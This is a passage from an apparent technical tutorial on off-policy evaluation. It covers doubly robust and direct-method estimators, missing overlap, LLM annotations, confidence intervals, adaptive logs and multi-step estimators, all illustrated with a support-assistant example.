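The dataset has only two policies, and its benchmark assumes that clicks on an item do not depend on the items shown beside it. The random log for men's items had only 452,949 records, so resamples of 300,000 overlap heavily and share much of the same sampling error. The methods could therefore rank differently on a new week of data, even where the reported differences are statistically significant.

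### When the direct method beats DR

The direct method has the lower mean squared error when its squared bias is smaller than the variance it avoids. For the assistant with a propensity of 1% and the reward model that ignores context, this is true for logs of up to about 1,500 requests. With the original propensity of 10%, the limit is about 340. The direct method therefore does best with small logs, weak overlap, noisy rewards and a reasonably accurate reward model.

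The Open Bandit results fit this pattern. When the Thompson resamples had 10,000 records, the direct method had a lower error than DR for all items (0.80 against 1.20), men's items (3.04 against 3.75) and women's items (2.67 against 3.06). With 300,000 records, DR was more accurate on all three, though only slightly for women's items.

Results from the random log show that the better method is hard to predict. With 300,000 records, the direct method had little more than a third of DR's error for women's items but about three times DR's error for all items. The choice of reward model also matters. For all items with the Thompson log, replacing gradient-boosted trees with logistic regression raised the direct method's error from 1.03 to 1.60 and DR's from 0.48 to 2.25. IPS, which uses no reward model, had an error of 0.49.

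The average weighted residual provides some evidence about the direct method's bias. But in the assistant's log of 1,000 requests, it is −0.096 with a standard error of 0.119, so an analyst could easily find no significant difference from zero even though the direct method is badly biased.

### When the logging policy never took the action

If some of the target policy's actions have zero propensity, no choice of weights can recover their rewards. Tamano (2025), in *DOLCE*, derives the resulting bias of DR when the other propensities are correct:

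E[Σ_{a: π0(a|x)=0} π(a|x)(q̂(x,a) − q(x,a))]

This is the reward model's average error on exactly those actions that the log cannot test.

One option is to report bounds, such as the range of 0.40 to 0.90 calculated earlier for the assistant that never sends worked answers to hard requests. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the width of the range equals the share of the target policy's actions that the logging policy never takes. With 10,000 logged requests, sampling error widens the assistant's range to about 0.39 to 0.91, and more data would barely narrow it.

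Outside knowledge can narrow the range. If worked answers succeed no more often on hard requests than on easy ones, the upper bound drops from 0.90 to 0.80. If the two success rates also differ by at most 25 percentage points, the lower bound rises to 0.675. Tamano cites Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), who derive bounds by assuming that rewards vary smoothly. Even wide bounds can be enough to choose between policies. If the current policy resolves only 35% of requests, the target policy is better even at the bottom of the original range.

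Another option is to evaluate a policy or population that the log covers better. Keeping only the easy requests gives an estimate of 0.80 with a standard error of about 0.008, but this is the target policy's value for only half of the traffic. The analyst can also evaluate an incremental intervention, a policy that multiplies the logging policy's odds of a worked answer by a fixed number. Multiplying the odds by 10 would raise a propensity of 1% to about 9% and one of 50% to about 91%. No weight can then exceed 10, and actions that the logging policy never takes still have zero probability. As Tamano points out, these methods estimate a different quantity from the original one.

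### Using earlier contexts

Tamano's own method tries to estimate the original policy value by using lagged contexts, which are contexts recorded at earlier times. For a lagged context x′, the weight is

w′(x′,a) = E[π(a|x) | x′] / E[π0(a|x) | x′]

Suppose the assistant never sends worked answers to hard requests, and the difficulty of a user's previous request does not predict the difficulty of the current one. The average propensity for a worked answer to the current request is 25%, whatever the previous request was. The lagged weight is therefore 4, even though the current propensity is zero for half of the requests.

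DOLCE puts this weight into the DR formula. If the reward model predicts 0.75 for easy requests and 0.55 for hard ones, both predictions are 0.05 too low and the direct method gives 0.65. A quarter of the records are worked answers to easy requests, with an average residual of +0.05. Multiplying these residuals by the weight of 4 and averaging over all records gives a correction of +0.05, which raises the estimate to the correct value of 0.70. Ordinary DR would give 0.675.

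This works because the model makes the same error on easy and hard requests. Tamano calls this condition residual invariance. For a given lagged context and action, the reward model's error must not depend on the current context. If the model instead predicted 0.80 for all worked answers, its logged residuals would average zero, and DOLCE would give 0.80. Nobody could detect the mistake from the log, because it contains no worked answers to hard requests.

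Tamano simulated logs of 1,000 records with five actions and increased the share of contexts in which the logging policy had only one possible action. The errors of IPS, DR and the direct method rose sharply. DOLCE's error stayed near zero over most of the range, and its 95% intervals had close to the intended coverage. But the simulation was designed to keep overlap in the lagged contexts, and its main setting made the effects of current and lagged contexts additive.

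A test on 16,043 intensive-care stays had little power to separate the methods, because overlap was good (the effective sample size was 13,676) and the true value of the policy being evaluated is unknown. That policy was a rule for giving drugs that raise blood pressure, and the reward was adequate blood pressure an hour later. The direct method, DR and DOLCE all gave an estimate of 0.953, and IPS gave 0.954.

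### Adding annotations of untried actions

An annotation is a predicted reward for an action the logging policy did not take in a given context. It can come from a human expert or a language model. *CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) studies how to add annotations to DR without letting their errors spread into the estimate.

Treating annotations as extra log records can cause bias even if the annotations are accurate. In a simulation with two contexts, this raised the root mean squared error from 0.108 for ordinary DR to 0.317. Mandyam and colleagues attribute the increase to a change in the mix of contexts. They also compared using the annotations only to train the reward model, only in the weighted correction, and in both.

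DR remains unbiased when the reward model is trained on annotations but the correction uses only observed rewards, provided overlap holds and the propensities are known. Poor annotations can still increase its variance. If the correction also uses annotations, their bias enters the estimate. For example, suppose annotations for both actions in the original assistant log are 0.10 too high, and the correction weights observed rewards and annotations equally. A fraction 1 − π0 of each action's annotation error then remains, so the estimate is 0.77 instead of 0.70.

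Overlap matters because annotations seem most useful where it fails. If the assistant never sent worked answers to hard requests, the log would have no residuals to correct errors in the annotations of those answers. A reward model that learned to overestimate the answers' reward by 0.10 would give DR a bias of 0.05.

Mandyam and colleagues also tested the estimators on hospital records of patients receiving potassium. They used 652 records of patients without kidney disease to evaluate the dosing policy for patients with kidney disease. OpenAI's o1 model provided annotations by predicting potassium levels after doses the patients had not received. With 100 annotations, the estimator that used them only in the reward model had the lowest error. More annotations helped at first and then made little difference.

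In *APRIL*, Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025) used annotations from five language models in the direct method, because they had to estimate the propensities and wanted to avoid errors in the weights. They split patients receiving potassium or sodium by sex, by a relevant disease, and by dose. Overlap was weakest in the split by dose, where annotations reduced the error by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium. In the split by sex, the two policies were nearly identical, so there was little to gain from annotations.

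The improvement levelled off at around 700 annotations for potassium and 500 for sodium. By then the doses were almost equally common in the combined data, and the team suggests using this balance as a signal to stop annotating. But balance does not show whether the annotations are accurate.

In both hospital studies, the "true" value was the average outcome of the patient group that supplied the target policy. These patients differed from those in the log in their health and possibly in how they responded to treatment. The measured errors therefore reflect both the difficulty of evaluating a new policy and the differences between patients, and it is unclear from these studies how much of the improvement would remain if both policies treated the same population.

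## Confidence intervals and the logs on which the usual one fails

The usual 95% confidence interval is the doubly robust (DR) estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the assistant, an efficient estimate from 10,000 requests gives 0.70 ± 0.023. As earlier sections explained, a few large weights or errors in both fitted models can make this interval miss the true value much more than 5% of the time. Other intervals work better for comparing two policies, for small logs, for checking results as they arrive, and for logs from systems that were learning while they collected the data.

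### Comparing two policies on one log

Suppose a rival policy sends worked answers to hard requests and short replies to easy ones, and short replies resolve 75% of easy requests. The rival's value is 0.675, which is 0.025 below the target policy's. Each estimate has a confidence interval of about ±0.023, so the intervals overlap, and an analyst might conclude that the log is not enough to tell which policy is better.

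A paired interval can separate them. For each record, the analyst subtracts the rival's DR score from the target policy's, then computes the mean and standard error of these differences. If the reward model is correct, the variance per record is

E[((π1(a|x) − π2(a|x))/π0(a|x))² σ²(x,a)] + Var(v1(x) − v2(x))

where π1 and π2 are the two policies and v1 and v2 are their mean rewards in each context. Wherever the policies choose actions with the same probabilities, the first term is zero. The assistant's two policies agree on hard requests, which contribute 1.20 to the variance of each separate estimate and nothing to the variance of the difference.

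| Interval for the difference, 10,000 requests | Variance per record | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the two separate variances | 2.76 | −0.008 to 0.058 |
| Paired | 0.35 | 0.013 to 0.037 |

Without pairing, the analyst would need about eight times as much data for the same precision. Pairing helps much less if the policies disagree on every request, because their weighted residuals then come from different records.

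### Intervals for small logs and repeated checks

The normal interval is an approximation for large logs. Finite-sample intervals have at least the stated coverage at any sample size, provided that the rewards have a known range. One standard kind is the empirical Bernstein interval. For scores between 0 and b with sample variance s², the lower limit of a 95% interval lies below the average by

√(2s² ln(80)/n) + 7b ln(80)/(3(n − 1))

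The second term allows for rare large scores that may be missing from the log. The assistant's IPS scores go up to 10, so at 10,000 requests this distance is 0.054 + 0.010 = 0.064, compared with 0.036 for the normal interval. If a tiny group of requests had a propensity of 1/1,000, b would be 1,000 and the second term alone would exceed 1, making the interval useless.

Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, give methods that do not require knowing the largest weight. One of them works like a series of bets. For each candidate value ν, a gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that the scores will average more than ν. Each record with score φ multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ(φ − ν), with λ set before the record is seen. With ν = 0.50 and λ = 0.1, a successful worked answer to a hard request, which has an IPS score of 10,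 multiplies the wealth by 1.95, and a short reply, which has a score of 0, multiplies it by 0.95.

If ν is the true policy value, the bets are fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 40 is then at most 1/40, or 2.5%. The lower confidence limit is the smallest ν for which the gambler's wealth has not yet reached 40. Repeating the procedure with 1 − r in place of r gives the upper limit.

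Analysts often look at results while data is still arriving and stop once a new policy looks better. A normal 95% interval checked at five equally spaced times has about a 14% chance of missing the true value at least once, and with unlimited checks it is certain to miss eventually. Because Ville's inequality covers all sample sizes, the betting limits form a confidence sequence, which contains the true value at all sample sizes at once with 95% probability. The analyst may therefore stop at any time.

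This protection makes the interval wider. The table shows how far the lower limit falls below the assistant's IPS estimate at 10,000 requests. The figures for Waudby-Smith and colleagues' closed-form bounds are approximate and come from the bounds' main terms.

| Interval | When it is valid | Distance to lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Large logs, size fixed in advance | 0.036 |
| Standard empirical Bernstein | Any size fixed in advance, largest weight known | 0.064 |
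| Waudby-Smith and colleagues, fixed size | Any size fixed in advance | 0.05 |
| Waudby-Smith and colleagues, confidence sequence | All sizes at once | 0.08 |

In simulations, Waudby-Smith and colleagues found that betting gave narrower intervals than their closed-form bounds. For fixed sample sizes, both gave narrower intervals than an earlier finite-sample method by Thomas and colleagues.

A reward model can narrow these intervals too, but DR scores can be far below zero when a heavily weighted action fails, so the gambler has to bet less to avoid going bankrupt. Waudby-Smith and colleagues therefore cap each prediction at k/w, which keeps every score above −k. Setting k to zero gives IPS, and removing the cap gives ordinary DR. A larger k narrows the interval in long logs and widens it in short ones.

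They also give a direct confidence sequence for the difference between two policies, based on the expression w1r − [1 − w2(1 − r)], which is never below −1. This sequence is narrower than one made by combining two separate sequences, but it loses much of the benefit of pairing because the expression equals w − 1 instead of zero when the policies agree. For the assistant and its rival, the expression's variance is 5.0 per record, compared with 1.55 for the paired difference of IPS scores.

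Another method, empirical likelihood, gives each logged record a probability and requires the importance weights to average 1 under these probabilities. The interval contains every policy value that such probabilities can produce without making the log too implausible. Its limits stay within the range of possible rewards. In large logs, it is about as narrow as the interval from IPS with the optimal constant baseline, which is ±0.023 for the assistant. However, the usual cut-off for "too implausible" comes from large-sample theory, so the interval has no finite-sample guarantee.

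### Logs from a system that was learning

Many systems update their policy as rewards arrive, so the logging policy at time t, π_t, depends on earlier records. DR scores can remain unbiased in such a log if the analyst uses the propensity from π_t and fits the reward model only to records before time t. Given that history, the weighted residual exactly corrects the model's average error, so each score has mean V, as does their average. This argument fails under ordinary cross-fitting because the training folds include later records, whose actions may depend on the reward being scored.

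However, an unbiased average may not be normally distributed. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a trial with two equally good actions, whose rewards have mean 0 and variance 1. In the first half, the system picks each action with probability 0.5. In the second half, it assigns probability 0.9 to whichever action has the higher average so far. The plain average of an action's rewards is biased downwards, because an action with unluckily low early rewards gets fewer later records to offset them.

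IPS removes this bias, but its precision depends on which action leads halfway through the trial. A score for action 1 has a variance of one over its propensity. The variance per record therefore averages (2 + 1.11)/2 = 1.56 if action 1 leads at the halfway point and (2 + 10)/2 = 6 if it trails. A longer trial does not remove this dependence, because chance still decides the leader and each case occurs half the time. Over many trials, the estimates follow a mixture of a narrow distribution and a wide one, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution. If a learning system lets the propensity approach zero, the variance of the scores grows without limit and a few late records can dominate the average.

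Hadad and colleagues restore normality by giving each score ψ_t a weight h_t that depends only on the past:

V̂_h = Σ_t h_t ψ_t / Σ_t h_t

For a policy that always takes one action, the simplest weight is the square root of that action's current propensity. Each weighted score then has about the same variance, so the numerator is equally noisy whichever action the logging policy comes to favor. In large logs, the estimate's error divided by its standard error is approximately normal. In the two-action trial, the weights also make the estimate more precise.

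| Propensity of action 1 in the second half | Variance of IPS | Variance with adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.56 | 1.46 |
| 0.1 | 6.00 | 3.82 |

The weights do not sum to a fixed number, which introduces a small bias that disappears as the log grows. Hadad and colleagues also propose weights that discount unlikely actions more strongly. In their simulations with three actions and up to 100,000 rounds, these weights gave narrower intervals with roughly correct coverage, even when the worst action had only about 50 records. Normal intervals around the plain average contained the true value far too rarely when the actions were equally or almost equally good.

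When actions depend on context, the noise does too. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (Zhan, Hadad and colleagues, 2021) approximates the variance of a score by Σ_a π(a|x)²/π_t(a|x), and either averages this over contexts or uses a separate weight for each context. To compare two policies, it replaces π² with (π1 − π2)², as in the paired formula. *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (Bibaut, Chambaz and colleagues, 2021) instead estimates each score's standard deviation from earlier records, reweighted to match the current policy, and divides the score by that estimate.

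| Method | Slowest exploration the theory allows | Coverage of 95% intervals in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Hadad and colleagues | Propensities of order t^(−α), α below 1 | Roughly 95% |
| Zhan and colleagues, one weight per round | α below 1/2 | About 95%, whether or not the actions differed |
| Zhan and colleagues, weights by context | α below 1/2 | About 95% when the actions differed, but not when they were equally good |
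| Bibaut and colleagues | α of at most 1/2, with a stricter limit for estimating the standard deviation | Close to 95%, and better than five other estimators |

These experiments went beyond the theorems' assumptions or measured coverage only roughly. In the simulation where Zhan and colleagues measured coverage, propensities could fall as fast as t^(−0.8), which their theorem does not allow. Bibaut and colleagues used 57 classification datasets and four target policies but only 64 repetitions of each, so each coverage figure is uncertain by about 5 percentage points. Their logging policy also explored very little, choosing at random in only about seven of 10,000 rounds on average after a short initial phase.

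On 86 classification datasets, Zhan and colleagues found that adaptive weights also usually reduced the root mean squared error of DR, in many cases by half.

The confidence sequences of Waudby-Smith and colleagues also work on logs collected by a learning algorithm, and they don't require the policy to converge or the propensities to stay above a known minimum. They do need overlap at every step, which rules out algorithms that always pick the action with the highest upper confidence bound, since these don't randomize.

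### When estimated propensities beat the recorded ones

In ordinary logs, estimating the propensities can make IPS more precise, but it does not lower the large-sample variance of DR with a good reward model. But in *The Adaptive Doubly Robust Estimator for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, Kato, Yasui and McAlinn (2021) found that estimated propensities often improved DR on learning logs. They fitted the propensity and reward models to earlier records only. The table shows root mean squared errors for logs of 1,000 decisions about handwritten digits.

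| Influence of the learning algorithm on the log | DR, true propensities | DR, estimated propensities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.162 | 0.046 |
| 0.4 | 0.112 | 0.028 |
| 0.1 | 0.085 | 0.086 |

The two versions have the same variance in very large logs, so the usual explanation for IPS does not apply. Kato and colleagues suggest that the true propensities vary too much while the system is learning, sometimes falling almost to zero, and that a fitted model smooths them. Smoothing would have much the same effect as clipping the weights.

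The experiment had only ten trials per setting, and the advantage disappeared when the learning algorithm had little influence. The theory also requires the logging policy to converge and the two fitted models to satisfy the product-rate condition. Recording the true propensities therefore makes sense, even if an analyst later tries estimated ones too.

### How a hidden cause could change the answer

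All these intervals depend on the assumption that no unrecorded cause affects both the action and the reward. A sensitivity analysis estimates how strong such a cause would have to be to change the conclusion.

Suppose support staff sometimes influenced which requests received worked answers, and the log does not show when. One common approach, the marginal sensitivity model, assumes that the hidden cause can raise or lower the odds of a worked answer by at most a factor Λ within each context. The correct weight for a worked answer then lies between

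1 + (1/π0 − 1)/Λ and 1 + (1/π0 − 1)Λ

With Λ = 2, the weights for hard requests lie between 5.5 and 19 instead of all being 10. They must still average 10 over the worked answers to hard requests. The success rate is lowest when the successes, which are 60% of these answers, have a weight of 5.5. The failures must then have a weight of 16.75, and the success rate is 0.6 × 5.5/10 = 0.33. The same calculation for easy requests gives weights of 1.75 for successes and 3 for failures, and a success rate of 0.70. The lowest possible policy value is therefore (0.33 + 0.70)/2 = 0.515.

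| Largest effect on the odds, Λ | Possible policy values |
|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden cause) | 0.700 |
| 1.2 | 0.654 to 0.738 |
| 1.5 | 0.585 to 0.777 |
| 2 | 0.515 to 0.815 |

More data does not narrow these ranges, and sampling error widens them. If the current policy resolves 60% of requests, the target policy is better for any Λ up to about 1.4. Whether a larger effect is plausible is a matter of judgement, but it can be compared with the effects of recorded variables. Overall, 30% of requests receive worked answers. The odds of a worked answer are lower than average by a factor of 3.9 for hard requests and higher by a factor of 2.3 for easy ones. A hidden cause with a much weaker effect than difficulty could therefore reverse the conclusion that the target policy is better.

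### Changed users and policies picked for their high scores

An interval estimates the policy's value for the users in the log, who may differ from future users. In one simulation by Waudby-Smith and colleagues, the policy's value changed abruptly after 1,000 records, and the betting interval stopped covering it. They offer another confidence sequence that covers the average value so far, however the value changes. But if the assistant's policy has a value of 0.70 for 10,000 requests and 0.64 for the next 10,000, that average is 0.67, which is too high as a forecast if the value stays at 0.64.

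Choosing the policy with the highest estimate from many candidates causes another error. Suppose 100 candidate policies all have a true value of 0.70, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 0.0117. On average, the highest estimate is about 0.729, and its ordinary 95% interval misses the true value 92% of the time. Candidates evaluated on the same log usually have correlated errors, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

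A simple remedy is to widen the 100 intervals until, with 95% probability, all of them contain their true values. Dividing the 5% error rate by 100 is enough, whether or not the estimates are correlated, and changes each interval from ±0.023 to ±0.041. The analyst could instead choose a policy on half of the log and evaluate it on the other half, which gives an interval of ±0.032 but makes the choice less reliable. Hadad and colleagues note that their adaptively weighted estimates can also be used in methods designed for hypotheses chosen after seeing the data. The section on language models covers simultaneous bounds for choosing how many replies to sample.

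### When the logged reward is only a proxy

The reward in a log is often a proxy for the outcome that matters. For example, a language model might judge whether the assistant's reply resolves a request, while the company cares whether the customer comes back with the same problem. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a paper from Spotify, studies when a company can release a change based on such offline scores, without a live trial. Its main example is a support agent.

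In *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?*, a post on Spotify's engineering blog, Schultzberg argues that a company needs to know whether changes that raise the offline score also improve the live outcome, not just whether the judge agrees with people on individual replies. The company can learn this only from past changes with both measurements. In the worked example, there are 200 past changes, and the true offline effects explain 60% of the variation in the true live effects. But only 80% of the variation in measured offline effects and 50% of the variation in measured live effects is real, and the rest is measurement noise. A naive analysis would therefore find that offline effects explain only 0.8 × 0.5 × 60% = 24% of the variation in live effects. Schultzberg warns that this could lead teams to dismiss a useful offline score. Subtracting the known measurement variances corrects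 for the noise.

Even a strong relationship between offline and live results leaves considerable risk. Suppose a change improves the offline score by 2 percentage points with a standard error of 1 point. The 95% interval just excludes zero, but under the example's assumptions there is a 19% chance that the change does not improve the live outcome. To keep this risk below 10%, Schultzberg would release a change without a live trial only if its score rose by at least 2.94 points, and reject it without a trial only if its score fell by at least 3.02 points. About 80% of changes would still need a live trial. These figures assume that true effects follow a joint normal distribution and that new changes resemble past ones.

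The judge can also favour one version. In another of Schultzberg's examples, a judge passes 90% of good replies from the old version but only 87% from the new one. A true improvement of 2 points then looks like a decline of 0.25 points, and judging more replies only narrows the interval around the wrong number. Human labels for samples from both versions can reveal this bias.

Schultzberg tried the method on 183 headline experiments from the news site Upworthy. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the live outcome was clicks. Both measurements were fairly precise, but after correction the ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in the effects on clicks. The required improvement was 134 points on a 100-point scale, so the rule would have required a live trial for every headline. A judge designed to predict clicks rather than rate clarity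 might have done better.

The relationship can also shift after a company starts relying on it. Once changes with high offline scores skip the live trial, the company no longer sees whether they help users, and the remaining trials may look the same as before. Schultzberg recommends sending a random share of these changes to live trials anyway.

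## Conversations and other multi-step interactions

In a conversation, the assistant's reply affects what the user writes next, so a new policy changes the contexts as well as the actions. The DR estimator extends to this case, but the importance weights of successive turns multiply. The achievable precision then depends heavily on how much of the past still matters at each turn.

Suppose every support conversation has two turns. In the first, the assistant either asks a clarifying question or guesses at an answer. The user then sends a second message, which is either clear or unclear.

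| First turn | How often the logging policy does this | Second messages that are clear |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | 20% | 80% |
| Guess | 80% | 30% |

In the second turn, the logging policy sends a worked answer half the time. Worked answers resolve 80% of clear requests and 40% of unclear ones, and the reward is 1 if the request is resolved. The target policy always asks a question and then sends a worked answer, so its value is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.72.

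If an analyst treated each second turn as a separate interaction, one-step IPS would give a worked answer a weight of 2 but leave the mix of clear and unclear messages as it was in the log. Only 40% of logged second messages are clear, so the estimate would converge to 0.56. It would miss the benefit of asking the question, which makes more of the later messages clear.

### How weights multiply

An episode is a whole sequence of T steps, such as a conversation. The log contains n independent episodes. At step t, the history h_t contains everything up to and including the current context x_t, and the one-step weight is w_t = π(a_t|h_t)/π0(a_t|h_t). The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's responses. The environment's responses cancel when we divide the target policy's product by the logging policy's, which leaves

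w_{1:t} = w_1 × w_2 × … × w_t

In the example, a question has a weight of 5 and a worked answer a weight of 2, so a conversation with both has a weight of 10. IPS multiplies each reward by the weights up to that step, because later actions cannot affect it:

V̂_IPS = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_t w_{1:t} r_t

This is unbiased, but small differences between the policies accumulate. Suppose the logging policy picks each of two actions half the time and the target policy picks one of them 72% of the time. The one-step weights are then 1.44 and 0.56, and their second moment, E[w_t²], is about 1.2. If that holds after every history, each further step multiplies the second moment of the product by about 1.2.

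| Steps | Second moment of the product | Effective sample size of 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 1,600 |
| 20 | 38 | 260 |
| 50 | 9,100 | 1 |

The mean weight is still 1 after twenty steps, but a typical episode, with ten actions of each kind, has a weight of 0.11. An episode with the favoured action at every step has a weight of about 1,600.

### The recursive doubly robust estimator

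Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, derived a multi-step DR estimator by treating each step as a one-step problem. Let D_t be the estimate, from a single episode, of the total reward from step t onwards. For IPS, it follows the recursion

D_t = w_t (r_t + D_{t+1}), with D_{T+1} = 0

This is one-step IPS in which the "reward" is r_t + D_{t+1}, the immediate reward plus the estimate for the rest of the episode. Its mean, given the history and the action, is q_t(h_t,a_t), the expected total reward from step t if the target policy makes all later choices. Averaging q_t over the target policy's actions gives v_t(h_t). These value functions take the place of the reward function, and applying the one-step DR formula at every step gives

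D_t = v̂_t(h_t) + w_t (r_t + D_{t+1} − q̂_t(h_t,a_t))

The policy estimate is the average of D_1 over episodes. It is unbiased when the propensities are correct, which can be shown by working backward from the last step. D_T is the ordinary one-step estimator, so its mean is v_T. The "reward" at step T−1 therefore has the right mean, so D_{T−1} has mean v_{T−1}, and the same argument applies to each earlier step.

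Suppose the value functions are correct and a conversation contains a question, a clear message and a successful worked answer. Then D_2 = 0.8 + 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 1.2, and D_1 = 0.72 + 5 × (1.2 − 0.72) = 3.12. If the worked answer had failed, D_1 would be −6.88. A conversation that began with a guess contributes 0.72.

Jiang and Li also give a recursion for the variance. Given everything before step t, and slightly condensed, it is

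Var(D_t) = Var(v_t) + E[Var(w_t Δ_t | h_t)] + E[w_t² Var(r_t + D_{t+1} | h_t, a_t)]

where Δ_t = q̂_t − q_t is the error of the value function. As in the one-step case, a perfect value function removes only the middle term. The noise in rewards and in users' responses remains, and each step multiplies the noise from all later steps by another squared weight.

No unbiased estimator can do better without further assumptions. Jiang and Li proved this for discrete contexts and actions, with the whole reward arriving at the end and the next context free to depend on the entire history. The variance per episode is then at least

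Σ_{t=1}^{T+1} E[w_{1:t−1}² Var(v_t | h_{t−1}, a_{t−1})]

where w_{1:0} = 1 and v_{T+1} is the final reward. DR with a perfect value function attains this bound. In the example, uncertainty about whether the second message will be clear contributes 0.13, and uncertainty about whether the worked answer will succeed contributes 1.76. The total of 1.89 compares with 6.68 for IPS.

Jiang and Li tested the estimator on Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They used 5,000 episodes of up to 100 steps, a logging policy that chose at random among three actions, and four target policies. When the data were suitably split between fitting the value function and evaluating the target policy, DR had lower error than IPS and self-normalised IPS for all four. The car's movements are deterministic, so a good value function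 leaves little noise for the weights to magnify. On a sailing task with random transitions, self-normalised IPS did as well as DR for two of the four target policies.

### Using weights for only part of an episode

Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote the recursion as a sum:

D_1 = v̂_1(h_1) + Σ_t w_{1:t} (r_t + v̂_{t+1}(h_{t+1}) − q̂_t(h_t,a_t))

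The bracket compares the prediction before a step with the reward and the updated prediction after it. Thomas and Brunskill's weighted DR estimator self-normalises the weights separately at each step. In their simulations, it always had the lowest mean squared error of the estimators that used weights throughout. A purely model-based estimate was sometimes about ten times more accurate.

Their MAGIC estimator therefore stops using weights after some step j and relies on the model for the rest of the episode. It computes such estimates for several values of j and averages them to minimise the estimated mean squared error. It measures each estimate's bias by its distance from a confidence interval around the fully weighted estimate. That interval is wide when the log is small, so MAGIC underestimates bias and relies more on the model, which may explain why it tended to revert to the direct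 method in the one-step tests described earlier. MAGIC did best in a simulation where hidden information made the model wrong about the early steps, though it was accurate afterwards.

### What the Markov property saves

A process has the Markov property if the next context and reward depend on the past only through the current context and action. In the example, this means that a worked answer to a clear message is equally likely to succeed whether the message followed a question or a guess. Worked answers to clear messages occur in 20% of logged conversations, but they follow a question in only 8% of all logged conversations. An estimator that allows for the full history can use only the 8% to estimate the success rate, while one that relies on the Markov property can use all 20%.

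*Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* turns this into an efficiency bound. It replaces the product w_{1:t} with the frequency ratio

μ_t(x,a) = (probability of x and a at step t under π) / (probability of x and a at step t under π0)

The frequency ratio is the average of the product of weights, w_{1:t}, over all histories that lead to the same context and action. Under the target policy, 80% of second messages are clear and every second message receives a worked answer, so the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4 for worked answers to clear messages and 0.2/0.3 = 0.67 for worked answers to unclear ones. The product of weights is 10 for either message if the conversation began with a question and 0 if it began with a guess.

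With μ_0 = 1 and v_{T+1} = 0, the efficient influence function is

φ = v_1(x_1) − V + Σ_t μ_t(x_t,a_t) [r_t + v_{t+1}(x_{t+1}) − q_t(x_t,a_t)]

and its variance is the bound:

Var(v_1) + Σ_t E[μ_t² Var(r_t + v_{t+1} | x_t, a_t)]

Without the Markov property, both formulas have w_{1:t} in place of μ_t, and the value functions depend on the whole history. As in the one-step case, knowing the propensities does not lower either bound. The table gives the results for the two-turn example, assuming both DR versions have correct value functions.

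| Estimator | Variance per conversation | Standard error at 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| IPS, products of weights | 6.68 | 0.026 |
| Frequency ratios without a value function | 3.78 | 0.019 |
| DR, products of weights | 1.89 | 0.014 |
| DR, frequency ratios | 0.67 | 0.008 |
| Live trial | 0.20 | 0.004 |

The second row corresponds to marginalised importance sampling, the approach of *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2019). Here the ratios are estimated by averaging the earlier weights for each kind of message.

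The difference grows with the episode length T. If rewards lie between 0 and R, no one-step weight exceeds C and no frequency ratio exceeds C′, the bound is at most C^T R²T² with full history dependence and C′R²T² under the Markov property. These are upper limits, but *Double Reinforcement Learning* also proves that the history-based bound itself grows exponentially if the policies keep differing and the outcomes stay noisy. The polynomial rate requires C′ to stay moderate as T grows. If the target policy leads users into situations that the logging policy rarely produced, the frequency ratios can also be enormous.

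### Fitting the two functions

An analyst can fit the value functions backwards from the last step. The analyst first regresses the final reward on the last context and action to get q̂_T, then averages q̂_T over the target policy's actions to get v̂_T. The next regression predicts r_{T−1} + v̂_T from the context and action at step T−1, and the process repeats back to the first step. One way to estimate the frequency ratios is to regress the product of earlier weights on the current context and multiply the prediction by the current one-step weight. In the example, 40% of clear messages followed a question with a weight of 5 and the rest have an earlier weight of 0, so the average earlier weight is 2. A worked answer has a one-step weight of 2, so its estimated ratio is 4.

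Cross-fitting works as before, except that all the steps of one episode must go into the same fold. DR then reaches the Markov bound if both fitted functions converge to the truth and, at every step,

‖μ̂_t − μ_t‖ · ‖q̂_t − q_t‖ shrinks faster than 1/√n

The estimate is still consistent if, at each step, only one of the two functions converges to the truth.

Recorded propensities help less here than in the one-step case. They determine the products of weights exactly, so the history-based estimator remains consistent whatever value function is used. But frequency ratios also depend on how often each policy reaches each context, which the analyst has to estimate. If there are few distinct contexts, the error in this estimate shrinks like 1/√n, and the value function only has to converge. The product-rate condition still applies when contexts are rich, even though the propensities are known.

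The paper's main simulation had about 30 steps, two actions and known propensities. The logging policy chose one of the actions about half the time, and the target policy chose that same action about a fifth of the time. The table gives root mean squared errors for 4,500 episodes.

| Wrong model | IPS | DR, products | Direct method | Frequency ratios alone | DR, frequency ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
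| Neither | 20.2 | 6.6 | 0.43 | 21.5 | 0.43 |
| Value function | 20.2 | 34.4 | 10.8 | 21.5 | 5.5 |
| Frequency ratio | 20.2 | 6.6 | 0.43 | 53.5 | 0.44 |

DR with products of weights is unbiased, but it did worse than IPS when the value function was wrong. The large errors are uncertain even after 50,000 repetitions; the error of 5.5, for example, has a standard error of 2.0. The direct method matched DR whenever its value function was right, so in this simulation the ratios were useful only as protection against a wrong value function.

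### Interactions with no fixed end

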